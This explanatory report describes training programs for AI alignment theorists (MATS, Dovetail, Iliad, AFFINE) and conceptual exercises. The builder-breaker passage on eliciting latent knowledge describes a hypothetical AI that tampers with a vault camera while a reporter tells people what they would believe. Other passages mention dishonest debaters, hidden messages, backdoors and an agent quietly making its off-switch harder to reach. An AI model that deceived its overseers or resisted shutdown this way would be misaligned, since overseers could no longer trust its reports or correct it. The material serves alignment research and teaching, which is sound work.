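Altair encouraged explanatory posts because writing one shows an author where their understanding stops. He acknowledged that they take time away from new results, and that someone more skilled might have produced results in three months. He also admitted that he had produced no research result in three years and couldn't keep up with four fellows on four different projects. Most of the fellows had chosen what interested them, but he later thought some would have been just as happy to share a project, which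 would have let him help more.

Dovetail then received money from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It advertised a ten-week fellowship for 2025, extendable to a full year, in a group of roughly four to six people led by Altair and Alfred Harwood. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists what fellows presented in early 2026. Léo Cymbalista introduced the existing field of computational mechanics, and Santiago Cifuentes extended a recent theorem about agents.

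That theorem shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose the agent is told to make an event happen either at most k times in 100 tries or more than k times. If it switches from attempting "more than k" to attempting "at most k" when k reaches about 30, it must put the chance of the event near 30 percent. Cifuentes extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds the agent can't fully observe. He had something to present about three months after joining in November 2025. Starting from a published theorem probably helped, because he didn't have to find the question himself.

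### Do apprentices inherit their mentor's framing?

Shimi's worry about inherited assumptions can apply as early as admissions. Richard Ngo, who designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, now mentors people on a theory of "coalitional agency", which is about multi-agent intelligence and how agents change their values. MATS's *Richard Ngo* page recommends the stream mainly to people who are strong in mathematics, have read his work on the subject and find it interesting. He said on an earlier version of the page that he could mentor people better on topics close to his own. He is probably right, since mentors notice mistakes most easily in topics they know well, but the better mentoring gives participants a good reason to stick to his topics.

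A defender of apprenticeship could answer that people need to see how good research is done before they can do it differently. Rohan's experience offers some support. When Wentworth asked participants to invent tools for alignment as important as the microscope was for biology, Rohan came up with little and wanted more examples from the history of science first. Rohan had much more success trying to define a concept mathematically, having first read an essay by the researcher Andrew Critch on why it was needed. Refine also offers some support, since its participants had no assigned mentors and, in Shimi's view, took too long to understand the problem.

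Newcomers seem to need examples, but these can come from more than one person. Larsen had two mentors with different views. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to explain the behavior of neural networks mathematically, MATS fellows typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work, and some have several mentors. People across the field whom MATS interviewed in 2024 said that conceptual researchers are especially likely to become attached to an early idea, and that they improve through regular debate with many others.

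*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argued that participants were supposed to pick up scientific method from their mentors by "osmosis", which works only as well as the mentor understands that method. MATS participants also have only months with their mentors, while university students have years with their advisors. The letter called for seminars in the philosophy of science. Shimi had made a similar suggestion, and MATS organizers planned to use his reading list on the history of science.

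MATS reported that participants rated seminars lower when attendance was compulsory than in the next two cohorts, when it was optional. Attendance at optional sessions fell as participants became busier with their projects. The ratings are a poor test of whether participants learned anything, because someone with ten weeks to finish a project may resent a class that would only be useful years later.

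One MATS mentor described a similar pressure on the research itself. Even if a mentor wants participants to spend their time thinking, an easily recognized project helps their careers more. The mentor had spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, had produced only some blog posts, and believed this had led to deeper thinking later, so for a recent cohort the mentor chose people who seemed happy to do the same. A newcomer without a technical background replied that mentors willing to allow this were very hard to find.

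Altair now has an agenda of his own, and Larsen left research for advocacy, so MATS participants don't always continue their mentors' work. The participant who stayed with Kosoy's agenda may have made a sound decision. These few careers can't show whether apprenticeship makes people less original, because that would require a comparison with similar people who had no mentor.

### How much of MATS is theory

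Theory is a small part of MATS, but its share is hard to follow over time because MATS has changed its categories. In winter 2024–25, agent foundations was part of "agency", one of five tracks. MATS defined agency as work on how to model ideal agents, how they interact, and how to align them with each other. The track also included cooperative AI, research on inferring people's values, and "shard theory", which studies how learned values develop. In 2026, agent foundations belongs to a theory track that also covers AI welfare and the theory of interpretability.

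MATS describes seven streams in the theory track of the program that began on 28 September 2026. Only one, led by Abram Demski, is mainly agent foundations. The others are ARC's stream and streams on singular learning theory, provable security, interpretability methods, collective intelligence, and the moral status of AI systems. Some of these involve a lot of experiments or software, so counting streams overstates how much of the track is theoretical in the narrower sense.

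Demski's stream is about when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He meets each participant for an hour a week and the whole group for two, and they settle on a topic by about the second week. He says a participant's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. On a scale of 1 to 10, someone with 5 in both would score 25, while someone with 9 in one and 1 in the other would score 9. He explains that a philosopher without mathematics would struggle to produce proofs, and a mathematician without philosophy might not know which theorems are worth proving.

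MATS as a whole grew from 63 participants in winter 2023–24 to 98 in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, and 120 in summer 2026. Interpretability already accounted for 52 percent of presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort. A MATS organizer later said the share of strong conceptual thinkers seemed to have fallen while their number had generally risen, and attributed this to a shift towards experimental mentors and agendas.

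MATS reports 527 alumni as of 2026 and says 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. The 80 percent figure combines all streams and counts an engineer at an AI company the same as a mathematician working on Kosoy's agenda, so it doesn't show how many theory participants found theoretical work.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

Few employers were looking for new theorists. In winter and spring 2024, MATS held 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and others, and divided researchers into three types. Connectors, the type Kidd wrote about, link theory with experiments, and MATS cited examples such as Christiano and Hubinger. Iterators are strong experimenters who quickly see from one result what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

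| Type of work | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | iterators | amplifiers |
| Technical safety organizations with fewer than 10 staff | iterators | machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff | amplifiers | iterators |
| Independent research | iterators | connectors |

Small organizations had usually formed around one connector's idea and needed people to carry it out. One interviewee said an organization could use another person with big ideas only if the ideas were "really good". Funders of independent research preferred proposals that built on a few existing directions. Researchers who did no experiments had even fewer options, because most connectors can run experiments, and MATS saw few openings for theory that didn't concern present-day methods.

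MATS decided to favor iterators, who are easier to identify, train and place. It said choosing people who were already "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. For connectors, it wanted to be more like a residency, with plenty of contact with other researchers and less weight on what they produced in a few months.

A reader objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious weakness in the interviews if the aim is to find new approaches, because organizations that don't exist yet aren't hiring. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organizations would need. The interviews are therefore good evidence about the job market in 2024 but poor evidence about how many conceptual researchers the field should train.

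MATS interviewed 23 people in late 2025 and found that employers still mostly wanted iterators. But a majority of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work. Interviewees also said three-month projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision.

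### Which mentors are scarce

MATS has many more willing mentors than it can support. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for about 223 participants, but MATS expected to have 80 places. It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 percent for winter 2026.

Organizations lack experienced people with time to supervise. In MATS's winter 2023–24 survey, 95 percent of mentors said an additional participant would take time from their own projects. In late 2025, employers said the shortage of senior researchers was a major obstacle to growth, because each can supervise only a few people well.

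So few people work in theory streams that individual decisions matter a great deal. MATS counted one person who worked on agent foundations among the 12 advisors who rated prospective mentors for winter 2024–25. It gave extra weight to specialists' ratings when choosing mentors in neglected areas, so for agent foundations it relied heavily on one person's judgment. When Kosoy moved to PIBBSS, a whole research agenda went with her, and she planned to accept no more than four people in 2025.

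Training more theorists requires both mentors willing to teach and money to pay their students. Kosoy was ready to mentor in 2025 but had no funding, and Altair wished he had more to offer the strong applicants he saw. Altair also turned away some people because they were too advanced for him to help. A less established mentor like him can bring beginners into agent foundations, but the people closest to doing original work still need one of the few senior theorists.

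## Taught courses and peer-taught seminars: Iliad and AFFINE

A senior theorist can supervise only a few people at once. In 2026, two organizations tried to prepare more newcomers than that allows. Iliad had specialists turn their knowledge into lessons and exercises for a whole class, while AFFINE gave newcomers a list of topics and had them teach one another.

### From a residency to a course

Iliad's course grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad and PIBBSS scheduled for January and February 2026 in London. PIBBSS (2025) invited doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, and offered them $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. Residents could choose from 35 topics. The organizers marked 20 as more developed and left the rest, including embedded agency and decision theory, largely for residents to work out. Each resident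 would work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders in the hope of 6 to 24 more months of support. The plan suited people who could already start a line of research, but it left little time to teach the field.

Iliad then split its training into two programs. According to Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, the Intensive would provide coursework and the Fellowship would provide mentored research. The organizers had originally advertised the first Fellowship, from June to August 2026, as the next residency.

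A separate course let Iliad admit people who knew mathematics but not alignment. Iliad also considers research experience, general competence and motivation, but it said it would select people for the later 2026 programs by "estimated mathematical strength". When a prospective applicant asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses were enough, Iliad replied that they were, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could fill in the rest.

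### One subject a day

The Intensive normally runs for four weeks, five days a week, from ten until six. Excluding breaks, that is about six and a half hours of learning a day, which Iliad considers close to the limit of how long people can concentrate. Iliad gives participants $5,000 for travel and housing, and provides lunch and dinner on weekdays. Participants listen to lectures, read papers, discuss them in groups, write code and solve mathematical exercises alone or in pairs. Iliad's early impression was that they liked the exercises and coding, and wanted several kinds of activity each day.

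Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel published *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* in May 2026 so that others could study the lessons independently and suggest improvements. The course has 19 modules, each meant for one day. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had struggled to get anything written at Refine, is now Iliad's executive director. Iliad's director of education credits the network Gietelink Oldenziel built for the curriculum's range, because about 15 people each wrote about their own specialty.

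| Subject | Modules | What participants study |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | what an AI system should aim for, how companies train models to behave, and what a system can learn about people's goals from their choices |
| Learning | 5 | why deep learning works, including singular learning theory, and which training examples cause which behavior |
| Abstractions and interpretability | 4 | how to train a network and examine its insides, and whether different agents form the same concepts |
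| Agency | 4 | reinforcement learning, idealized agents, agent foundations, and how agents model the world |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | debate between AI systems, hidden messages and backdoors, and what one can prove about a network |

The module on debate shows the level of the theory. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps, which is too long for a person to check. One system states what the computer's memory should contain at the halfway point, and the other says whether the error comes before or after it. They repeat this with the disputed half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which a person can check. Participants prove how powerful this method is in an idealized setting and then study where it fails. Many real questions depend on human judgment and don't divide into checkable steps, and a dishonest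 debater may offer an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw.

One day per subject is very little. MIRI's first workshop spent a week on the Löbian obstacle, which is about whether a system can trust its successor. The Intensive covers it in its single day on agent foundations, along with coherence arguments, logical uncertainty, decision theory and the thermodynamics of optimization. Participants can learn which questions exist and where to read more, but will hardly have time to work on one long enough to get stuck.

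### An exercise with an answer, and a premise in dispute

On the day about reinforcement learning, participants choose between coding exercises and a sheet of proofs. One of the tasks on the theoretical side is to solve the Bellman equation. This equation describes how much reward an agent can expect from each state it might be in, if it counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, it is

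v = r + γPv

Here v lists the values of the states, r lists their immediate rewards, P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)v = r, where I is the identity matrix. Because γ is less than 1, the matrix in brackets has an inverse, so

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

A machine earns 1 at every step while it works, has a 90 percent chance of still working at the next step, and earns nothing once it breaks. If γ is 0.9, the value of a working machine is v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, so v = 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

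Participants can check this answer themselves, and a whole class can do the exercise without a theorist in the room, so this kind of course scales better than an apprenticeship. But the exercise starts from a given reward, so it gives no practice in deciding whether a reward is a good way to describe what people want. Iliad covers that question in lectures and discussion on other days.

When specialists write down the field's reasoning for newcomers, they can include inferences that have already been challenged, as Iliad did in a passage on coherence arguments. The passage describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the agent will pay a dollar for each trade up, it can swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, and end up with B again and three dollars less. Iliad concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it has a utility function. Elliott Thornley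 had argued against this inference during the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, since an agent that leaves some options unranked can also avoid the losses by remembering what it has already turned down.

A reader made the same objection under the post and was surprised that the passage didn't address it. Another reader agreed but pointed out that many real tasks do have a complete ranking of outcomes, such as making a profit, where more is better. The course's module on idealized agents does examine what happens when one drops the assumptions behind utility functions, but someone who read only the passage on coherence would think a disputed step was settled. Shimi had worried that newcomers absorb assumptions from their mentors. They can also absorb them from a textbook, though publishing the text let outsiders notice the problem.

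### The way into the Fellowship

The Fellowship lasts about three months and is harder to enter than the Intensive. Iliad told one applicant that it was hard to get in without either substantial research experience involving a lot of mathematics or a good performance in the Intensive. Iliad doesn't require a doctorate, but it wants the sort of people who would have one or be working on one. For a mathematician with no research record, the Intensive also serves as an admissions test. Iliad's staff watch participants for four weeks, compared with the four days MIRI had with Arthur at AIRCS. But the exercises mostly have agreed answers, so the staff learn less about how a candidate handles open questions.

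The fall Fellowship began on 7 September 2026 alongside that month's Intensive, and fellows can attend the Intensive's lectures. Iliad doesn't have enough staff, so it has started using fellows as teachers. This gives fellows a reason to learn the material thoroughly, but it means that some teachers are still in training themselves.

### What Iliad has reported since April

Iliad's director of education described the course's first months in an August 2026 post, Iliad (2026). About 16 people took part in April, 15 in June and 37 in August, when Iliad ran a three-week version in Berkeley. The number of applicants per cohort rose tenfold between April and September, which implies about 400 for September, given 40 in April. Iliad had scheduled monthly courses through November and hoped to run two a month in 2027, in London and the Bay Area, if it found the money and enough applicants.

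The director acknowledged that hardly any module in April had been ready more than two days before someone taught it, and that lessons often came in the order that suited the teachers' schedules rather than the one easiest to learn from. Iliad had also decided only partway through the summer Fellowship what it wanted fellows to produce. The director thought the course was already good, but that the praise and interest probably owed more to its novelty and Iliad's outreach than to its quality.

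Participants in the April course generally liked and recommended it, but some complained about uneven teaching and others weren't convinced by the choice of topics. In August Iliad was looking for more teachers and teaching assistants, and for a lead teacher to coach them. It also wanted written materials good enough for participants to fall back on when a teacher explains something badly. A commenter had put the existing materials on the reading list for the newest Dovetail fellowship, and wrote that people there really liked them.

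All this shows that many people with mathematical training want such a course, but not how much they learn from it. Iliad's August account doesn't cover how many participants went on to the Fellowship, what they learned to prove or explain, or what research they did afterwards. It may be too early to report on their research, but Iliad could measure learning with a test on the first and last days, since so much of its material has right answers.

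### AFFINE: a month of learning by teaching

AFFINE sought people with technical skill of almost any kind, including in philosophy, finance or science communication, and required no prior knowledge of AI safety, according to its fundraising proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). It budgeted $179,520 for about 35 people, or roughly $5,100 each, and a private funder covered the cost. Thirty people came, most with a background in science or engineering. So many had applied that AFFINE also opened a free online version.

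According to AFFINE's call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the organizers drew up a list of topics that might matter for aligning a superintelligent system. A participant would choose a topic, read about it, think it over, discuss it with others, and then teach it to another participant, usually one-on-one.

An app matched participants who wanted to learn a topic with others who could teach it. It collected reading on each topic, and participants could mark the topics they were able and willing to explain. In the organizers' account of an imagined but typical day, a participant looks in the app for someone to explain geometric rationality, an approach to decisions that uses geometric averages where the standard theory uses ordinary ones, and arranges a session for the next day. Planned talks and workshops took up four days of the week,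 and participants organized their own sessions on two others.

The organizers chose this design both because they had doubts about mentoring and because they thought teaching makes people reorganize what they know. Someone who can follow a proof about idealized agents on paper may not realize they never understood one of its assumptions until a listener asks why it is there. Alex Altair encouraged Dovetail's fellows to write explanatory posts for much the same reason, but a listener, unlike a reader, can ask questions on the spot.

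When newcomers to this field teach each other, they can agree on a mistake about, say, what it means for an AI system to have a goal, and have no way to discover it. Unlike physics students, they can't look up the answer, so they need someone more experienced nearby. AFFINE's retrospective thanks 19 mentors, including the organizers Bagiński, Persson and Hölzer, as well as Abram Demski, Richard Ngo, Vanessa Kosoy and the Refine participant Linda Linsefors. Some mentors stayed, and others visited or joined remotely to give a talk. AFFINE says that most of the learning still came from other participants, which may be true. But the seminar doesn't show that peer teaching works without mentors, because its thirty newcomers had unusually good access to the field's theorists.

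### Would studying the problem teach people to work on it?

Before the seminar, Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, criticized the proposal for having no model of how people become good at it. He thought researchers need to notice when they are confused, and to keep thinking when there is no obvious next step. In his experience, the hardest part was getting people to seriously attempt the real problem. They would turn to something easier, or read and study mathematics instead. He argued that linear algebra, though it may be difficult, is a tempting way to avoid that problem because a student at least knows what to do next. He expected that a month of studying the literature would not reliably teach the skills he had in mind.

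Bagiński replied that he knew about these difficulties. The organizers would put a lot of effort into passing on such skills, he said, but they didn't expect most participants to acquire them. He saw the seminar mainly as preparation, in which people would come to understand the problem and learn which approaches fail and why. The best of them would then have another eleven months to develop as researchers.

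That order is sensible, but the second part had not begun by June 2026, so participants had received only the preparation. AFFINE was then raising money and still hoped to start a longer fellowship. The organizers had estimated that a minimal version of the year would cost about $60,000 beyond the seminar and an ideal one about $1.4 million. Mayer was nevertheless willing to help, and the retrospective lists him as a mentor.

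### Participants looked for something to produce

The organizers tried to design incentives that would steer participants towards open-ended thinking. They told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned, but found that people didn't believe it. Participants tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and to do well at that. The organizers believed they finally succeeded by telling participants outright that they were there for ambitious theoretical work, not for experiments or anything on which they could make significant progress in a month.

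AFFINE blamed the outside world, where people are judged on what they produce. But it had also given participants a reason to doubt its promise not to judge their output. It had announced that it hoped to choose about ten of them for a paid year, partly for how well they worked with others. It intended this to encourage cooperation, and perhaps it did, but it also meant that participants were being assessed, as Arthur had been at AIRCS.

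The organizers believe participants became freer in their thinking, but admit they can't measure this. They point to how often people filled and refilled the whiteboards in the common rooms instead of reading or writing papers. This is evidence that behavior changed once the goal was clear, but not that the conversations at the whiteboards were good. Participants may simply have been doing what they had just heard the organizers wanted.

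Some participants didn't want to become researchers, and instead worked in governance or public communication, or hoped to. AFFINE at first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar. It changed its mind after these participants reported that the month had been much more useful to them than events about governance, and it now plans to admit some people like them on purpose. It reasons that someone who understands why the theory is unsettled will be less easily impressed by a minor technical advance.

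### The survey and the plans for a second seminar

AFFINE surveyed participants about a month after the seminar. On a scale of one to ten, the averages were:

- 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it,
- 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem,
- 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity,
- 8.1 for its long-term effect on their mental state.

They were still in touch with 7.3 other people from the seminar on average, and had followed through on most of the plans they had made there. The organizers introduced these results by writing that "the numbers don't matter". The 8.6 is the figure closest to AFFINE's goal, but it measures how much participants felt their model had changed, not whether the new one was better. The number of lasting contacts is more concrete, and these contacts matter because beginners in the field have trouble finding anyone to criticize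 their ideas.

For the next seminar, the organizers want to explain the mission from the start and begin with a curriculum on the hard problems and on where existing models fall short. Shimi had reached a similar conclusion after Refine. They also want to give each participant a mentor as a point of contact, and to add workshops on research skills such as builder-breaker, an exercise in proposing solutions and finding cases where they fail. The app, which had matched people by articles, would instead match them by the models they have formed themselves. Above all, the organizers want less on the schedule and more time at the whiteboard. These aims conflict to some extent, since a curriculum and extra workshops take up time. Individual mentors would also bring AFFINE closer to the apprenticeship model it had set out to avoid.

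AFFINE has scheduled the second seminar for January 2027 and has discussed working with the organizers of PIBBSS. It also planned to study Wentworth's MATS training and the MIRI workshops before then, and to test new workshops on volunteers.

### Will AI make it more valuable to find the right question?

AFFINE's organizers defend a month without results partly by predicting that the bottleneck will become people who can frame problems and judge how machines frame them. They expect AI to keep improving faster at well-specified research than at framing problems, because developers can easily reward a correct proof or a working program but not a good framing. As evidence that AI is advancing at well-specified work, they quote Demski, who felt that with Claude 4.8 he could "just keep going" in a way he couldn't before.

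Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents more carefully in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave the agents the central question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. They knew the difficulties better than an ordinary reviewer would because they had worked on the same questions. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

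This fits AFFINE's forecast in one respect, since the agents could carry out well-specified tasks but failed at the more open part of the work. However, they failed even though they were given questions already framed in the papers, so the experiment points to a wider gap than the one AFFINE describes. In July 2026, people were still needed to decide what to try, interpret the results and judge when an answer was good enough, and an experienced experimenter can have those skills without being good at conceptual research.

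Two papers are also a small sample, and both were about machine learning, which has agreed methods and standards that alignment theory lacks. The graders could have undervalued an approach unlike their own. More importantly, AFFINE's claim is about a trend, and a single test can't show whether AI systems are improving more slowly at open-ended work than at engineering. That would require repeating the test on later models. If those models made progress on the questions as well, the case for training people in framing would depend on the need to judge the systems' output.

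That need is also an argument for a course like Iliad's. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system for a theorem showing that a certain kind of agent will let people switch it off. Software may be able to check the proof, but she still has to decide whether the definition of "let people switch it off" rules out an agent that quietly makes the switch harder to reach. AFFINE's participants spend a month practicing that sort of judgment, but a researcher has to be able to read the definition before she can judge it.

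## Exercises used to practise conceptual reasoning

A conceptual researcher has to come up with ideas, state them precisely and decide which questions are worth her time. She also has to judge whether a definition, such as one for "let people switch it off", is good enough. Several programs had exercises for one or more of these skills. The exercise with the best published example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers used it in their own work.

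### Builder-breaker

In each round of builder-breaker, one side proposes a solution and the other describes a case in which it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through several rounds about an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

The system predicts what a camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence that leads to a video people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks good. But the predictor, the part of the system that predicts the video, could do so correctly only by taking the tampering into account. ARC therefore wanted to train an additional part, the reporter, to use the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the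 room.

Each round has up to five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which the training might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people label the training examples.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the good reporter after all.

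If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another case. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

The breaker's case can be unlikely but must be possible. The reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, the system must be able to interpret the question, and the predictor's calculations must contain the right answer. A case where the reporter's answer is that the diamond is in the room when a thief has it meets this standard, but a dispute about whether some odd event counts as "tampering" doesn't.

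### Three rounds about the diamond

The builder starts by having people label only scenes they fully understand. In these scenes, a weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on them will also answer honestly about harder scenes.

The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of facts linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might record what is at each point in space, while a person's net has a single entry for where the diamond is. A good reporter translates between the two nets by looking up the points and working out whether the diamond is in the vault. But training could also produce what Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, a reporter that looks only at the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from them. People understood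 every scene used in training, so both reporters answer all the training questions correctly, and the training data can't favor the translator. When the vault's AI later finds a trick that fools people, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

ARC argues that a predictor could work like a Bayes net at least some of the time, and that it would be strange if a sound method failed in such a simple case. This answers the possible objection that no real network is a Bayes net.

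In the next proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, so it no longer looks as good as the translator.

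The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter fails in training only when the predictor misses the operator's trick, and then the translator fails too. But the vault's AI might one day exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the reporter would miss this because it checks only for weaknesses a person could think of.

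The builder then tries to extend what people know by having AI assistants help them do science. The operator uses the new knowledge to stage tampering that the thorough person from the previous round would miss. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent.

The breaker answers that training a network to predict something may take much less computing than discovering an explanation that people can understand. ARC gives the example of protein folding, where a model that explains why a protein takes its shape may need far more computing to train than one that predicts the shape. ARC also requires that a solution add only a little to the computing needed to train the system without it. Within that limit, human science may fall short of what the vault's AI has learned, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the limit allows still fails to detect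 some tricks.

In all three rounds, the bad reporter reports what people would believe instead of what is true. Each proposal helps people find out more, and each reply describes something they still couldn't find out. Participants learn more by noticing this pattern than by treating the three objections as separate. ARC's next proposal is to have people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing they recognize as a diamond. The problem of matching a system's concepts to people's own is called ontology identification.

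ARC also held a prize competition in which outsiders played the builder. *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If the video leaves a 10 percent chance that someone has stolen the diamond, this reporter can say "stolen" one time in ten, so its answers vary regardless of whether the diamond is there.

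Builder-breaker gives newcomers criticism within minutes, which Shimi thought they badly lacked. It works less well if the breaker is vague. The objection "the AI might deceive us" applies to nearly every proposal and teaches the builder nothing. ARC allows informal arguments, but players should be able to make them more precise when asked. The exercise also rules out methods that would work in most real cases. ARC accepts this because a method that relies on people outsmarting the AI could stop working soon after AI overtakes them, leaving little time to replace it.

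### Looking for obstacles that recur

John Wentworth applied a similar procedure to alignment as a whole. *MATS Models* (2022), his account of training his MATS participants that summer, describes the "game tree of alignment". Participants list strategies, how each one fails, how to patch the failure, how the patch fails, and so on. Once the tree becomes unmanageable, they look for problems that appear in many branches.

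In the summer, about 15 people wrote the tree as one enormous nested list. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that they couldn't work with it. The following winter he had people work in groups of two or three. One person listed proposals and the others criticized them, aiming for breadth over depth. Four weeks later they repeated the exercise after reading published arguments about why alignment is hard. Rohan, a participant who described the winter training in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, noticed that doing the exercise quickly required knowing many proposals and their weaknesses by heart, and suggested that beginners look them up as they go.

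The game tree is mainly an exercise in choosing questions. Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on minor problems or strategies that can't work, and that a problem found in many branches is more likely to matter. His evidence is that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all ended up working on ontology identification. According to Wentworth, Christiano reached that problem within months of adopting builder-breaker, after years on what Wentworth considers dead ends. This is suggestive, but Christiano was already an experienced theorist, and Wentworth is judging success by whether someone reached the problem he himself had chosen.

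### From an intuition to a mathematical claim

Wentworth's conjecture workshop is for pairs. One person has an intuition, and the other, the facilitator, helps them turn it into a mathematical claim without adding ideas. His example is a party:

1. Tell a concrete story. A host wants ten people in one room on a particular night. If each of them could do 20 different things that evening, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion, and the host wants one of them.
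2. Make a concrete claim. The ten calendar invitations must all give the same time and place, or the party won't happen.
3. Generalize it. To steer part of the world into a small set of outcomes, a system's actions have to "point in the same direction".
4. State it formally. Wentworth scores each outcome X by log P′(X), where P′ is a probability distribution over outcomes in which the party succeeds. Many of the host's actions must have an expected score near the top of the possible range.
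5. "Wiggle" the example. Change details of the story and see whether the mathematics allows the same changes. The host could phone the guests instead, so the formal statement shouldn't depend on calendars. If half the guests got the wrong date, the statement should no longer hold.

The facilitator keeps asking for physical examples, has the other person repeat the general claim slowly, and asks what kind of mathematical object each part of it is. Wentworth found that practically nobody was annoying enough about this. He also warned facilitators against suggesting solutions, because they can easily replace the other person's vague idea with their own by accident. This is a practical answer to Shimi's worry about mentors, since a mentor who only asks for examples is less likely to pass on a way of framing the problem.

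In the winter workshop, many participants defined a concept but never claimed anything about it. A conjecture needs some properties to assume and others to derive from them. In the party example, their mistake could mean assuming that many actions have high expected scores without trying to show that the invitations must then agree. Wentworth later said he should have put much more emphasis on this requirement. Rohan found the exercise exciting but couldn't quickly think of a suitable statement, so he used one that didn't really make sense.

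Rohan got further with a related exercise about the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Small groups had about ten minutes to define "boundary" mathematically with as few assumptions as possible. Everyone then took one group's definition and made it more precise or looked for mistakes. They also defined power or control, which the definition relied on, and asked what would go wrong if an AI system respected boundaries as they had defined them. None of them thought they had found the right definition. The exercise is useful partly because it makes people criticize their own formal statement, which they might otherwise trust just because it is formal.

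### Keeping an example in mind

In another drill, a participant reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after every sentence to give a concrete example of what it might mean. The participant guesses at terms instead of looking them up, and a partner objects whenever an example is too abstract. Participants then do the same with an argument that one of them explains aloud.

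Wentworth's winter group began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous function from a disk to itself leaves at least one point in place. Rotating a disk, for example, leaves its center in place. The theorem doesn't hold for a ring, which is a disk with a hole in the middle, because rotating a ring moves every point. Someone who keeps such examples in mind can see which conditions matter and will more easily notice when a speaker claims too much.

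In the framing exercise, participants instead start with a concept and look for new examples of it. They might have to find three stable equilibria unlike any they had thought of before, and say what the concept reveals about each. One possible example is supermarket queues, which tend to even out because shoppers join the shortest one. A participant could then ask what would happen if shoppers couldn't see all the queues. According to Wentworth, the usual reason people fail to apply a mathematical idea is that they don't notice it applies. Looking for unusual examples also forces participants to decide what is essential to the idea. Rohan thought the exercise was pretty good but suited some concepts much better than others.

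### Asking which problem matters

Near the end of the winter training, participants answered "Hamming questions", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Participants spent five minutes writing answers to each set of questions, used the answers to plan a project the next day, and then presented the plan to Wentworth for criticism. Rohan found the questions very useful, though some sets worked better than others. Rohan also enjoyed the feedback session, but thought its value came mostly from interesting remarks by Wentworth that people could also find in his posts. Rohan thought a more concrete plan would probably have made the session more useful.

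Two other exercises were meant to expose questions that people overlook. In the hypercomputer exercise, participants imagined a device that runs any program almost instantly, then sketched a program for a hard task, such as finding the goal, if any, that a neural network is pursuing internally. They could leave parts unwritten but had to think about each part's inputs and outputs. Because computing power was no longer a limit, the parts they still couldn't write should show what they didn't understand. Rohan was too stuck to start, so he never reached those parts.

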